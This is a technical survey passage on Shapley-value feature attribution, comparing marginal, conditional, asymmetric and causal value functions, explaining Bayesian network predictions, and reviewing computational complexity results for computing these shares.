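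Chen and colleagues illustrate the first position with loans. They trained a logistic regression to predict default, ranked each applicant's inputs by marginal and by conditional Shapley value, and replaced up to ten inputs with their averages, starting with the highest-ranked. The predicted risk fell much faster when they followed the marginal ranking. This result was almost guaranteed, because in a model that is linear in log-odds, an input's marginal Shapley value in log-odds is exactly the change from replacing its average with the applicant's value. The experiment confirms that marginal values suit an applicant who wants to know which entries to change, provided that the applicant can change one without affecting the others.

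For the other position, they took measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. The model was a lasso regression, which tends to pick one input from a correlated group and ignore the rest. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 genes because it also credited relevant genes that the lasso had dropped. But a marginal ranking did about as well with an elastic net, a regression that spreads weight over correlated inputs. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while the conditional calculation took six hours, so a biologist could change the model instead of the value function.

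Credit for ignored inputs can be useful in an audit. Chen and colleagues fitted a linear model to predict death within five years, leaving out body mass index. When they listed the index as an input anyway, it received conditional credit because it correlates with waist circumference and other inputs that the model does use. They suggest that this could reveal a model that relies on stand-ins for a characteristic its designers left out. An auditor who wants to know whether predictions carry information about that characteristic needs a different share from Sundararajan and Najmi's auditor, who wants to know whether the program reads it.

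### When the model is itself a joint distribution

So far the model has been a function $f$, with the distribution of its inputs specified separately. A Bayesian network includes both. We can compute $P(Y=1\mid x_S)$ from it for any set $S$, and this probability is the conditional value function.

Ordinary machine learning requires estimating these conditional predictions. Olsen and Christensen use TabPFN, a neural network trained in advance on more than 100 million artificial data sets, which can predict from any subset of inputs without retraining. A Bayesian network allows exact calculation, although *Beyond Shapley* (2026) notes that this is hard in general.

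This changes what "true to the model" means. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues show that a classifier's conditional value function approaches $P(Y=1\mid x_S)$ as the classifier approaches the true probabilities. For a coherent joint model, the value function already equals the model's own $P(Y=1\mid x_S)$, even if the model is wrong about the world. Conditional shares are true to the model because the averaging uses the model's own distribution. They are true to the data only as far as the network fits the data.

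When the model is a joint distribution, "an input the model does not use" can only mean an input that the other evidence screens off. Janzing and colleagues' program reads $x_1$ and never reads $x_2$, so $x_2$ is unused in the plain sense. In the chain, middle makes no difference to the prediction once near is known, but the network uses middle whenever near is missing. pyAgrum also explains cases with unobserved inputs, without any change to the network. If $Z$ is unobserved, $X_0$ and $R$ can affect the prediction even though their marginal values in the table are zero.

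If two variables are exact copies of the target, the question of which one the model uses has no answer. We could write the prediction as a function of either copy. The two formulas could give different results only if the copies differed, and the model assigns that a probability of zero.

Impossible combinations can also leave the marginal version undefined. In the original alarm example, the alarm always rings during a power cut. If we reveal the power cut first, the marginal version fills in the alarm from its overall distribution, in which the alarm is silent 81% of the time. The calculation then requires the probability of a burglary given a power cut and a silent alarm, which is zero divided by zero. Depending on which number between 0 and 1 we substitute, the power cut's marginal Shapley value can be anything from −0.45 to −0.04. Its conditional value is defined, at −0.213, because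 that calculation never involves a silent alarm during a power cut.

The conditional version is therefore the natural choice for explaining how evidence changed a network's prediction. The marginal version can still help with a narrower question, such as which recorded values would have changed the final probability if someone had mistyped them. In the chain, only a mistake in the value of near would have changed it, which fits the marginal shares of 0.4 for near and 0 for the others.

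## Restricting the orders with causal knowledge

The value function determines the size of every step but not the weight given to each order. With equal weights, the oven's dial setting and its temperature get equal credit for the burnt cake. Someone who knows that the dial sets the temperature may prefer to use only the orders that reveal the dial setting before the temperature.

### Unequal weights

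Frye and colleagues call the result an asymmetric Shapley value. It averages the same steps as the Shapley value, but each order $\pi$ has its own weight $w(\pi)$. The weights are at least zero and add up to one:

$$\phi_i^{(w)}=\sum_{\pi}w(\pi)\Big[v(P_i(\pi)\cup\{i\})-v(P_i(\pi))\Big].$$

Weighting all orders equally gives the Shapley value, and putting all the weight on one order gives that order's sequential attribution. Frye and colleagues use the conditional value function throughout.

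The weights also decide who gets the credit for interactions. Štrumbelj and Kononenko's number $I(W)$ is the part of the change in the prediction that appears only when all members of $W$ are known. In any order, this part arrives with the last member of $W$, so

$$\phi_i^{(w)}=\sum_{W\ni i}I(W)\cdot P_w(i\text{ comes last in }W).$$

When all orders have equal weight, every member of $W$ is equally likely to come last, so the Shapley value splits interactions equally. If causes always come before their effects, an interaction between a cause and its effect goes entirely to the effect.

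In the infection example, contact influences both tests through the infection. We can therefore either always reveal contact before the tests or always reveal it after them, and average over the two orders that remain.

| Orders used | Contact $C$ | Test $A$ | Test $B$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six | 0.216 | 0.400 | 0.223 |
| Contact before both tests | 0.200 | 0.401 | 0.238 |
| Both tests before contact | 0.139 | 0.446 | 0.254 |

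Contact's average attribution is larger over all six orders than under either restriction. Its largest steps, 0.294 and 0.324, occur when it is revealed between the two tests, and both restrictions exclude those orders.

### What remains without symmetry

Frye and colleagues state that asymmetric Shapley values are the only rules that satisfy efficiency, linearity and nullity. They take the theorem from game theory, where these averages are called random-order values. They cite Weber (1988), *Probabilistic values for games*, and a survey by Monderer and Samet (2002), *Variations on the shapley value*.

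With two inputs, linearity and nullity imply that each input's share is a weighted sum of its own two steps, one for being revealed first and one for being revealed last. If input 1's first-place step has weight $a$, then input 2's last-place step must also have weight $a$ for the shares to add up to the whole change, and the other two steps must each have weight $1-a$. The shares are therefore a weighted average over the two orders, with weight $a$ on the order that reveals input 1 first and $1-a$ on the other.

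But the three axioms don't keep $a$ between 0 and 1. With $a=1.5$, two exact copies of the target would get 0.75 and −0.25, although neither copy ever lowers the prediction. Weber's theorem excludes this with a further axiom, monotonicity, which forbids negative shares if revealing inputs never lowers $v$. Khmelnitskaya (1999), in *Marginalist and efficient values for TU games*, describes Weber's axioms as the classical ones with monotonicity in place of symmetry, and shows that without monotonicity, order weights can be negative. So Frye and colleagues' statement is slightly too strong, because dropping symmetry leaves exactly the asymmetric Shapley values only if we also require monotonicity.

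### Causes first or effects first

Frye and colleagues propose two ways to weight the orders. The distal approach uses only orders in which every known cause comes before its effects, and weights those orders equally. A cause then gets credit for everything it reveals about its effects, and the effects get credit only for what they add. The proximate approach puts effects before their causes, so a cause gets credit only for what its effects leave unexplained.

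In the chain where far influences middle, middle influences near and near influences the target, each approach allows only one order. The distal approach gives far, middle and near shares of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2. The proximate approach gives them 0, 0 and 0.4. Averaging over all orders gave 0.033, 0.083 and 0.283.

Neither approach requires a complete causal graph. Knowing only that one input causes another rules out half of the orders, and all orders remain possible without any causal knowledge.

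Variables can also be revealed in time order. Frye and colleagues trained a network to recognise epileptic seizures from one second of brain activity, recorded in 178 steps. When they revealed the steps in sequence, the shares fell about a hundredfold after the first 25 steps. Ordinary Shapley values varied less than tenfold over the whole second.

Each recording is an arbitrary snapshot of a seizure or of normal activity, so the early steps are not special, and starting from the end would probably have concentrated the credit there instead. The comparison also changed both the order and the value function, because the ordinary values used the marginal value function. A better reason to use the time order is that its shares have a clear meaning. When Frye and colleagues trained separate models on only the first $t$ steps, the models' accuracy closely followed the running total of the shares.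 Someone deciding how long to record could use that total without training the extra models.

### Sex and income in census data

Frye and colleagues also tried the distal approach on American census data. They trained a neural network to predict from 12 inputs whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. It was right for 85% of people, but always guessing the more common income class would have been right for 76%.

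Age, sex, native country and race came before the other eight inputs, which included education, marital status and occupation. This restriction keeps one order in 495. The shares divide up the model's accuracy over the whole population, where accuracy means the average probability the model gives to a person's actual income class.

Averaged over all orders, sex had a relatively small share of the accuracy. When the orders were restricted to those with the four background variables first, it had the largest share of any input, roughly 3 percentage points. Marital status, relationship, occupation and working hours carry information about sex, so when they are revealed before it, as they often are in unrestricted orders, they receive much of the credit that would otherwise go to sex.

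In this experiment, none of the four background variables lost credit when moved to the front, but this doesn't hold in general. In the parity example, moving one of the two coin flips to the front reduces its share from 0.25 to zero, because a flip is informative only once the other is known.

The result measures how well sex predicts income before the model receives any input that sex may have influenced. It doesn't show that sex caused 3 points' worth of income differences, because Frye and colleagues condition on sex rather than intervene on it. The share therefore includes every association between sex and the later inputs, whatever its origin.

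### A test for unfair discrimination

Suppose a university admits fewer women than men. That could be because women apply to more competitive departments, or because the university favours men within each department. Frye and colleagues treat the choice of department as a legitimate route by which gender may affect admission, and any route that bypasses it as unfair. They therefore reveal department before gender and check whether gender still contributes to the prediction.

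They simulated two sets of admissions with gender, department and test score as inputs. In both, 80% of women and 20% of men applied to the more competitive department. The fair process used only department and test score, and admitted 62% of men and 38% of women. (The formula in their appendix swaps the departments and, taken literally, would reverse these two figures.) The unfair process also favored applicants with a referral, which the data did not record. Two thirds of men and one third of women had a referral, and this process admitted 64% of men and 36% of women.

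The overall admission rates barely distinguish the two cases, and ordinary Shapley values give gender a nonzero share in both. When department is revealed first, gender's share is zero for the fair data and positive for the unfair data. The share is zero in the fair case because department d-separates gender from admission, whether or not the test score is also known. In the unfair process, the unrecorded referral leaves a second path from gender to admission open.

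Someone still has to decide which routes are legitimate. If the university had steered women towards the competitive department, this test would not detect it. The test can also give gender a nonzero share when the university ignores gender completely. Suppose an unrecorded talent affects both the choice of department and the chance of admission. Department is then a common effect of gender and talent, so revealing it makes gender informative about talent, and therefore about admission.

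### Why the local Markov property cannot choose the order

The distal and proximate approaches both require knowing which variables are causes. The local Markov property is not enough to identify them, because Markov equivalent graphs have different arrows but imply the same independencies. As *Explanatory causal effects for model agnostic explanations* (2022) points out, data alone can narrow the choice only to a group of equivalent graphs.

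Our chain of far, middle, near and $Y$ has four such graphs. In each, the arrows run outwards from a different one of the four variables. The same joint distribution satisfies the local Markov property for all four graphs, but their distal shares differ.

| Arrows start at | Orders with causes first | Far | Middle | Near |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far | Far, middle, near | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Middle | Middle, then far and near in either order | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
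| Near | Near, middle, far | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| $Y$ | Near, middle, far | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |

Every step comes from the joint distribution that the four graphs share, so the independencies can't favour one of these orders.

Sometimes the independencies do determine the arrows. In the alarm example, burglaries and power cuts are independent until we know whether the alarm rang. If the graph is faithful and there are no hidden common causes, only a graph with arrows from both into the alarm fits this pattern. The distal order puts the power cut before the alarm and gives both zero. The proximate order gives the alarm +0.426 and the power cut −0.426, so we still have to choose between the two explanations even when we know the whole graph.

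### When the target causes the inputs

Diagnosis raises a difficulty for the distal approach, because the target $Y$ is a disease and the inputs are symptoms it causes. If the chain runs towards $Y$, far is the root cause and gets credit for the influence it passes along through middle and near. If the chain starts at $Y$, near is the most immediate effect and gets all the credit, while middle and far get none. The credit changes even though the evidence, the joint distribution and the posterior of 0.9 are the same in both cases.

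One can reply that the rule always measures what an input adds once we know its causes among the other inputs. If near causes middle and middle causes far, then far really does add nothing. Frye and colleagues are also explaining a program's output, which always comes after its inputs, even when the disease came before the symptoms.

This is a good defence of the shares as statements about information. They still don't measure influence on the target, because no symptom influences the disease that caused it. A doctor who wants credit to follow the chain in a diagnosis could use the proximate approach, which here gives 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2, but then the explanation no longer follows the "causes first" principle.

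### Intervening instead of restricting the orders

Tom Heskes and colleagues, in *Causal Shapley Values*, use causal knowledge without excluding any orders. They change the value function to

$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}[f(X)\mid \mathrm{do}(X_S=x_S)],$$

the model's average output if someone set the inputs in $S$ to their observed values. Setting an input changes its effects but not its causes. Unlike cc-Shapley, which intervenes only on the context, this method also intervenes on the input it is measuring. The shares therefore still add up to the whole change in the prediction.

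We can see the difference in the earlier model $x_1+3x_2$. The inputs have mean zero, variance one and a correlation of 0.5, and both observed values are 1. Heskes and colleagues compare four causal explanations for such a correlation, using a simpler function that ignores $x_1$. We apply their calculation to $x_1+3x_2$ in the table, which lists the share of $x_1$ followed by that of $x_2$.

| Method | $x_1$ causes $x_2$ | $x_2$ causes $x_1$ | Hidden common cause | Each affects the other |
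|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 1, 3 | 1, 3 | 1, 3 | 1, 3 |
| Conditional | 1.5, 2.5 | 1.5, 2.5 | 1.5, 2.5 | 1.5, 2.5 |
| Conditional, causes first | 2.5, 1.5 | 0.5, 3.5 | 1.5, 2.5 | 1.5, 2.5 |
| Causal | 1.75, 2.25 | 0.75, 3.25 | 1, 3 | 1.5, 2.5 |

Restricting the orders can't distinguish a hidden common cause from mutual influence, because neither puts one input before the other. Intervening can distinguish them, because setting $x_1$ doesn't change $x_2$ if a hidden cause explains their correlation. In that case, the causal shares equal the marginal ones.

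Heskes and colleagues also split each step into a direct and an indirect effect. The direct effect comes from putting $x_i$ into the model while leaving the distribution of the still unknown inputs unchanged:

$$\mathbb{E}[f(x_{S\cup\{i\}},X_{\text{rest}})\mid \mathrm{do}(x_S)]-\mathbb{E}[f(X)\mid \mathrm{do}(x_S)].$$

The indirect effect is the rest of the step, which arises because setting $x_i$ changes those other inputs. Suppose $x_1$ causes $x_2$. If $x_1$ comes first, its own term rises by 1, and the expected value of $x_2$ rises by 0.5, which adds 1.5. If $x_2$ is already set, $x_1$ can't change it, so only the direct effect of 1 remains. Averaged over the two orders, the share of $x_1$ is 1.75, made up of a direct effect of 1 and an indirect effect of 0.75.

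The researchers tried this on a model of bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C., treating the season as a cause of the weather. They compared a day in October and a day in December 2012, both at about 13°C, for which the model predicted 6,117 and 6,241 rentals. Marginal values attributed both predictions almost entirely to temperature, although 13°C is cool for October and warm for December. Asymmetric values attributed them mostly to the season. Causal values attributed them to both season and temperature, and gave different explanations for the two days.

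Heskes and colleagues find this balance more natural. They cite a theory that people judge causes by imagining several scenarios, but also work suggesting that people mostly credit the root cause when events follow each other in time. They didn't test the explanations on users, but they recommend user testing.

Their strongest criticism of asymmetric values concerns arrows that carry no influence. The two coin flips in the parity example get 0.25 each. Adding an arrow of zero strength from the first flip to the second leaves the joint distribution unchanged. Yet under the distal approach, the first flip's share falls to 0 and the second's rises to 0.5, while the causal shares stay at 0.25 each. Frye and colleagues warn that wrong causal information would cancel the benefits of their method, and advise users to have an expert check it first. That check helps with wrong arrows, but not with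 a link so weak that its existence hardly matters.

Causal Shapley values don't measure a change in belief, though. In the infection example, observing a positive test $A$ raises the probability of infection from 0.10 to 0.50, but forcing the test to read positive would leave it at 0.10. The causal value function gives 0.32, the same as the marginal one, and 0.32 is the right number for studying how the posterior formula responds to its inputs.

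Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention*, distinguish this from the do-Shapley value, which measures how interventions affect the target itself. If the chain starts at $Y$, every input correctly has a do-Shapley value of zero because none influences $Y$, but these values do not explain the rise from 0.5 to 0.9.

### Computing shares for every equivalent graph

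Causal Shapley values also depend on the graph, and one response is to try several. Bucur's *A Causal Perspective on Shapley Values* mentions a study of COVID-19 and social conditions in the United States that considered three plausible partial graphs.

Roos, Gerwinn and colleagues (2026) do this systematically in *Improving Local Explainability by Learning Causal Graphs from Data*. They use data to learn the set of graphs that encode the same independencies, then compute the causal Shapley values for each graph. The user gets a list of explanations instead of one.

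For the chain, we can work out the list by hand.

| Arrows start at | Far | Middle | Near |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far | 0.033 | 0.083 | 0.283 |
| Middle | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Near or $Y$ | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |

Near has the largest share in every graph, but whether far deserves any credit depends on the direction of the arrows. Two of the four graphs give the same shares because they lead to the same distributions after an intervention on the inputs. Roos and colleagues use such overlaps to avoid repeating calculations.

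In tests on synthetic and real data, the explanations agreed better with the true causal effects than Shapley values that ignore causal relations. Even when the method learned the wrong set of graphs, its explanations were in most settings closer on average to the true causal Shapley values than marginal or conditional Shapley values were. This is encouraging for someone who wants causal Shapley values but lacks a graph. It is not evidence that causal Shapley values are the right explanation of a change in belief, because they were the standard of comparison.

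### Weights for individual inputs

The distal approach weights all permitted orders equally. In *Priority-Aware Shapley Value*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) combine strict rules about which inputs must come first with a weight $\lambda_i$ for each input that pushes it later or earlier within those rules. They intend the weights to reflect considerations such as trust, so that a less trusted source tends to come later and is credited with what it adds to the more trusted ones.

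To see how the weights work, build an order from the back. At each stage, the inputs that may come last among those remaining are the ones that no other remaining input has to follow. Let $M_t$ be this set when $t$ inputs remain, and $\pi_t$ the input in position $t$. The probability of an order that obeys the rules is proportional to

$$\prod_{t=1}^{n}\frac{\lambda_{\pi_t}\,|M_t|}{\sum_{k\in M_t}\lambda_k}.$$

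A large $\lambda_i$ makes $i$ likely to come late in the order whenever the rules allow it. The factor $|M_t|$, the number of inputs in the set, corrects a bias toward some orders over others. Suppose $a$ must come before $b$, and $c$ is free. Choosing the last input at random at each stage produces $a,b,c$ half the time, and $a,c,b$ and $c,a,b$ a quarter of the time each. With the correction and equal weights, all three orders are equally likely.

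Lee and colleagues repeated the census experiment with two graphs. One put the same four background variables first, as before. The other added more detailed relations, some of which an AI system had suggested, such as education coming before occupation. The shares changed noticeably, although the data, the model and the value function were the same. So people who agree that causes should come first can still get different explanations, depending on how many causal relations they include.

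They then varied one input's weight at a time, from 1/256 to 256, and called this priority sweeping. Age, sex and race lost credit when they came later, while occupation, relationship and native country gained it. The shares of marital status and capital losses stayed fairly stable, and those of native country and relationship changed the most. An unstable share depends heavily on the choice of order. A share that stays stable could still change under a different graph, since the weights can never reverse an arrow.

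The method can also divide credit among suppliers of training data. In an experiment with images of handwritten digits, one supplier had only copied images from others. Lee and colleagues thought ordinary Shapley values gave the copier too much credit. When the originals had to come before the copies, the copier's value could become negative.

### Ordering the arrows instead of the variables

Sun and colleagues object that the distal approach never credits a cause for its interactions with its effects. Suppose $X_1$ influences both $X_2$ and the output, and $X_2$ also influences the output. Since $X_1$ always comes first, its share never reflects how much its direct influence adds once $X_2$ is known. By the earlier formula with $I(W)$, the whole interaction goes to $X_2$.

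The method, DAG-SHAP, reveals arrows instead of variables. Revealing an arrow passes the observed value of its starting variable along that arrow only. An arrow into a variable must be revealed before the arrows out of it. In this example, the arrow from $X_1$ to $X_2$ must come before the one from $X_2$ to the output, but the direct arrow from $X_1$ to the output can come at any point, which leaves three possible orders. A variable's share is the sum of its outgoing arrows' shares.

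Sun and colleagues compared five methods on simulated data, census data and data on young men's wages, each with a neural network. The table gives the average distance from their benchmark.

| Method | Simulated | Census | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAG-SHAP | 6.84 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Marginal | 19.80 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| Conditional | 31.02 | 0.61 | 2.44 |
| Causal | 58.75 | 0.21 | 0.52 |
| Asymmetric | 78.92 | 0.63 | 1.76 |

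DAG-SHAP came closest to the benchmark every time, but the researchers built the benchmark themselves. They split each cause into copies, one for each arrow leaving it, calculated asymmetric causal values for the copies and added them up. This is almost the same as giving credit to each arrow separately. The results therefore show that DAG-SHAP reproduces this way of dividing credit, but they are weak evidence that this way is correct.

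The method is also sensitive to arrows that have no influence, though less so than the distal approach. In the parity example with a zero-strength arrow from the first flip to the second, the direct arrow from the first flip comes last in one of the three permitted orders. The first flip therefore gets a third of the total change of 0.5, about 0.167, and the second gets about 0.333. Without the arrow between the flips, each would get 0.25.

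## Computing the average over orders

One can list every order of three inputs by hand, but 20 inputs have about $2.4\times10^{18}$ orders. The time needed to compute the shares is the number of predictions required multiplied by the time each one takes, and either factor can make the calculation impractical.

### Sets instead of orders

A step depends only on the set of inputs that came before it, so a program needs to compute each prediction $v(S)$ only once. For 20 inputs there are $2^{20}=1{,}048{,}576$ sets. At a millisecond per prediction, computing them all takes about 17 minutes, whereas going through every order at a millisecond each would take 77 million years. But each additional input doubles the number of sets, so 30 inputs take 12 days and 40 take 35 years.

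Computing one prediction from a Bayesian network requires summing over all the variables whose values are unknown. A program can sum them out one at a time and store the intermediate results in tables. These tables stay small in a chain but can grow exponentially in a densely connected network. *A combination of exact algorithms for inference on Bayesian belief networks* (Suermondt and Cooper, 1991) cites Cooper's result that exact inference in arbitrary networks is NP-hard. A method whose running time grew only as a fixed power of the network's size would therefore lead to similarly fast methods for a huge range of other problems that have none known. Inference is much easier in some classes of network. *Beyond Shapley* gives the example of polytrees, which contain no loops even if one ignores the direction of the arrows.

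### Sampling orders and storing predictions

Averaging over a random sample of orders reduces the number of predictions needed. A program can also store the prediction for each set of revealed variables and reuse it when another order reaches the same set.

Storing predictions for reuse saves roughly a third of the work for a thousand random orders of 20 inputs. These orders pass through 21,000 sets, counting the empty set and the full set each time, and about 14,400 of the sets are different on average. Most of the savings come from very small and very large sets, which repeat more often because there are fewer of them, with only 20 sets of one input compared to 184,756 sets of ten.

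In the chain of far, middle and near, far contributes 0.1 in a third of the orders and nothing in the others. Its average contribution is therefore 0.033, with a standard deviation of 0.047 across orders. The standard error of an average estimated from sampled orders is this standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of orders sampled. It is about 0.005 for 100 orders and falls to 0.0005 for 10,000, while the standard deviation stays at 0.047.

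After 100 orders, the standard error for near is 0.009, which is larger than for far but only 3% of near's share, compared with 14% for far. Estimating a small share to the same relative accuracy often takes more orders.

Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for averages of bounded quantities, gives a guarantee that doesn't require knowing the standard deviation. On the probability scale every step lies between −1 and 1, so about 74,000 orders are enough to put a given share within 0.01 of its true value with 95% probability, regardless of the number of inputs. This bound is very conservative, since about 85 orders would be enough for "far". The guarantee doesn't apply in log-odds, where steps can be arbitrarily large.

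All this assumes exact predictions. If a program also estimates the predictions and stores one estimate for each set of revealed variables, every order that passes through a set reuses the same estimate, so drawing more orders does not average its error away.

### What the graph saves

In a chain of $n$ inputs, the prediction depends only on the closest known input, so there are $n+1$ distinct predictions, including the prior. For 20 inputs, that is 21 predictions instead of 1,048,576. The formula for sharing the gains in a chain gives exact shares from these predictions, so sampling is unnecessary.

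In other graphs, a program can check before each step whether the revealed inputs d-separate the next one from the target. If they do, the step is zero and the program can skip the calculation. The check only requires searching the graph, which usually takes much less computation than inference.

In a chain, an input can have a nonzero step only if it is closer to the target than every input revealed before it. A random order of $n$ inputs contains on average $1+\frac12+\dots+\frac1n$ such steps, or about 3.6 for 20 inputs. The program has to repeat the check for every new set of revealed inputs, because revealing a common effect can make an irrelevant input relevant, as revealing the alarm did for the power cut.

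### L-Shapley and C-Shapley

Chen, Song and colleagues (2018) reduce the number of sets by assuming that distant inputs barely interact. In one of their examples, a film review that reads "It is not heartwarming or entertaining. It just sucks.", the importance of "not" depends mostly on the words near it. Their methods place the inputs on a graph that shows which ones are close together, such as a line for words or a grid for pixels. The graph doesn't have to be a Bayesian network.

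L-Shapley (L for "local") computes an input's ordinary Shapley value using only the inputs at most $k$ edges away. For $d$ inputs on a line, this takes about $2^{2k}d$ predictions. A text of 100 words with $k=2$ needs 1,600 predictions, compared with $2^{100}$ for the exact calculation.

C-Shapley, where C stands for "connected", also leaves out sets with gaps. On a line, it uses only unbroken runs of inputs, and gives each run $U$ that contains the input the weight

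$$\frac{2}{(|U|+2)(|U|+1)|U|}.$$

This is the probability that, in a random order, the input completes the run before either of the two inputs bordering the run appears. The number of predictions grows only as $k^2d$. But the formula assumes that every run has a bordering input on both sides, so it gives too little weight to runs at the end of a line. For a one-word text, it would give the word a third of the change in the prediction instead of all of it.

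Chen and colleagues prove error bounds for a value function based on expected log-probability. For L-Shapley, they require a group $S$ of inputs within $k$ edges of $X_i$, including $X_i$ itself, such that $X_i$ is almost independent of everything outside the group. They measure dependence by

$$I_a(X_i;X_V\mid X_U)=\mathbb{E}\left|\ln\frac{P(X_i,X_V\mid X_U)}{P(X_i\mid X_U)\,P(X_V\mid X_U)}\right|.$$

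This must be at most $\varepsilon$ for every set $V$ outside the group and every set $U$ of other inputs inside it, both with and without the target known. The average error of L-Shapley is then at most $4\varepsilon$. The bound for C-Shapley is $6\varepsilon$, but it requires a further condition. Given the rest of a run, $X_i$ must also be almost independent of the inputs that are neither in the run nor adjacent to it.

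The Markov property of a chain isn't enough to make the error zero, because $U$ can be empty, and far is independent of near only once middle is known. For the probabilities in the chain, L-Shapley with $k=1$ gives far 0.050 instead of 0.033 and near 0.300 instead of 0.283. Middle neighbours both other variables, so its share of 0.083 is exact. The shares add up to 0.433, although the prediction changed by only 0.4.

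In tests on three text classifiers, Chen and colleagues allowed each method four predictions per word, then masked the highest-ranked words and measured how far the log-odds of the predicted class fell. L-Shapley did best on film reviews, and both L-Shapley and C-Shapley beat the alternatives on news articles. On questions from Yahoo! Answers, C-Shapley did best by a large margin, while L-Shapley did poorly, probably because four predictions per word let it consider only a word's immediate neighbours. The tests replaced unknown words with blank padding instead of conditioning, so they support using the methods to find influential words but give little evidence of how accurately the methods estimate conditional Shapley values.

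### When predictions are cheap but the average is not

In a naive Bayes model, one class variable is the only parent of all the findings. Each prediction takes only a few multiplications, but computing the exact average over orders can still be intractable. *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues, 2020) proves this for a function that takes the class as one of its inputs and simply returns it. For this function, deciding whether the Shapley value of the class exceeds a given threshold is NP-hard.

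Their proof uses number partitioning, the problem of deciding whether a list of whole numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums. They turn each number into a finding whose weight of evidence is proportional to that number. They choose the prior so that a set of findings makes the class almost certain if their numbers add up to more than half the total, and almost impossible otherwise.

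If there is no equal split, then for every set, either the set or its complement exceeds half the total, and the Shapley value of the class is almost exactly 0.5. If there is an equal split, neither of its two groups exceeds half, which makes the value larger. The value is 0.500 for the numbers 1, 1 and 4, which have no equal split, and 0.583 for 1, 2 and 3, where 1 + 2 = 3. A fast method for computing these values would therefore also solve number partitioning quickly.

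In sequential-conditioning attribution, the target is never among the inputs, but the result still holds. If we add a test to the model that is positive exactly when the class is present, revealing a positive result has the same effect on the prediction as revealing the class. The test's share is therefore as hard to compute as the class's share.

The difficulty comes from measuring contributions in probability. In log-odds, each finding in a naive Bayes model with a two-valued target contributes the same weight of evidence in every order, so no averaging is needed. (A perfect test has an infinite weight.) The theorem also concerns only exact values. Sampling orders still gives good estimates when each prediction takes little computation, but the differences used in the proof can shrink exponentially as the list of numbers grows, so detecting them could take a very large number of orders.

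### Independent inputs

Van den Broeck and colleagues also show that if the inputs are independent, computing Shapley values is as hard as computing the model's expected output, up to a polynomial factor. Both computations take polynomial time for linear regression, decision trees and sums of trees. Both are #P-hard (at least as hard as counting the solutions to any problem in NP) for logistic regression, neural networks with sigmoid activations and naive Bayes classifiers. Here naive Bayes is the function being explained, whereas in the previous theorem it was the distribution of the inputs.

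For the tractable models, the proof gives a way to compute the shares without listing the sets. Suppose we want the share of one input, and each of the $n$ other inputs takes its observed value with probability $z/(1+z)$ and otherwise follows its usual distribution. The expected output is then a weighted average of the predictions for all sets, where each set of size $k$ has weight $z^k/(1+z)^n$. Computing this average for $n+1$ values of $z$ gives $n+1$ equations, which can be solved for the total of the predictions at each set size. These totals are enough because Shapley weights depend only on set size. For 20 two-valued inputs, each share requires 40 expected outputs.

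When the variables are not independent, computing conditional Shapley values can be #P-hard, even for a function that returns a single input. This is the case when the distribution is a data set with each row equally likely, although any one prediction takes only a single pass through the data.

This rules out an early claim that TreeSHAP computes conditional values for decision trees in polynomial time. Van den Broeck and colleagues show the error with a six-row dataset in which two binary inputs agree in four rows. When the second input is 0, the first is also 0 with probability 2/3. TreeSHAP instead uses 1/2, the fraction of all rows in which the first input is 0.

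### Markov chains and hidden states

Marzouk and de la Higuera (2024), in *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations under Markovian Distributions*, found the first polynomial-time method for conditional Shapley values with dependent inputs. The inputs must form a Markov chain whose starting and transition probabilities are all above zero. Their result covers three classes of model:

- decision trees;
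- disjoint DNFs, which are lists of conditions of which at most one can be true at a time;
- weighted automata, which read a sequence one symbol at a time and multiply by a matrix for each symbol.

In a Markov chain, a known input makes the inputs before it independent of those after it. A program can therefore add up the contributions of all the sets while moving along the chain. Marzouk and de la Higuera note that the method extends to chains in which each input depends on several previous ones, if that number is small.

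The result doesn't extend to hidden Markov models, in which the chain consists of unobserved states and each input depends on the state at its position. Knowing an input leaves the state at its position uncertain, so the inputs on one side can still help predict those on the other. A naive Bayes model with an unobserved class is the special case in which the state never changes.

*On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025) shows how the difficulty of computing Shapley values depends on the model, the distribution and the value function. These are the results for decision trees, linear regression, weighted automata and tree ensembles that predict a number.

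| Value function | Independent inputs | Data set as distribution | Hidden Markov model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | Polynomial | Polynomial | Polynomial |
| Conditional | Polynomial | Intractable | Intractable |

Computing Shapley values also takes polynomial time for these models when unknown inputs are filled in from one fixed reference case. But even this simplest version is provably intractable for tree ensembles that classify by voting and for the neural networks studied. Exact Shapley values are therefore much easier to compute for ensembles that add up their trees' outputs than for ensembles whose trees vote.

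A follow-up, *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (Marzouk, Bassan and Katz, 2025), considers only marginal values. It shows that, for trees, tree ensembles and linear models, many processors working in parallel can compute them in time that grows as a power of the logarithm of the problem's size. It also shows that, for neural networks whose weights and activations are all −1 or 1, computing marginal values takes polynomial time if the number of neurons per layer is bounded, but remains hard if only the number of layers is bounded.

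None of these marginal results helps to explain a Bayesian network's change in belief, which requires the conditional value function.

### Faster asymmetric values

Asymmetric Shapley values average over only some of the orders, which can make an intractable average tractable. *Beyond Shapley* (June 2026) proves this for inputs that follow a naive Bayes distribution, when every cause must be revealed before its effects. Asymmetric values then take polynomial time for exactly those families of models whose ordinary Shapley values take polynomial time with independent inputs. Decision trees are one such family, and their ordinary Shapley values are intractable under naive Bayes.

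The reason is that the class variable always comes first. Its share is the single step $v(\{\text{class}\})-v(\varnothing)$, and once its value is known the remaining inputs are independent. For the function in the hardness proof, which returns the class, the class gets the whole change and every finding gets zero.

This doesn't help with diagnosis, where the class is the target and stays hidden. No finding causes another, so the rule about causes allows every order of the findings, and the average is still the ordinary Shapley value.

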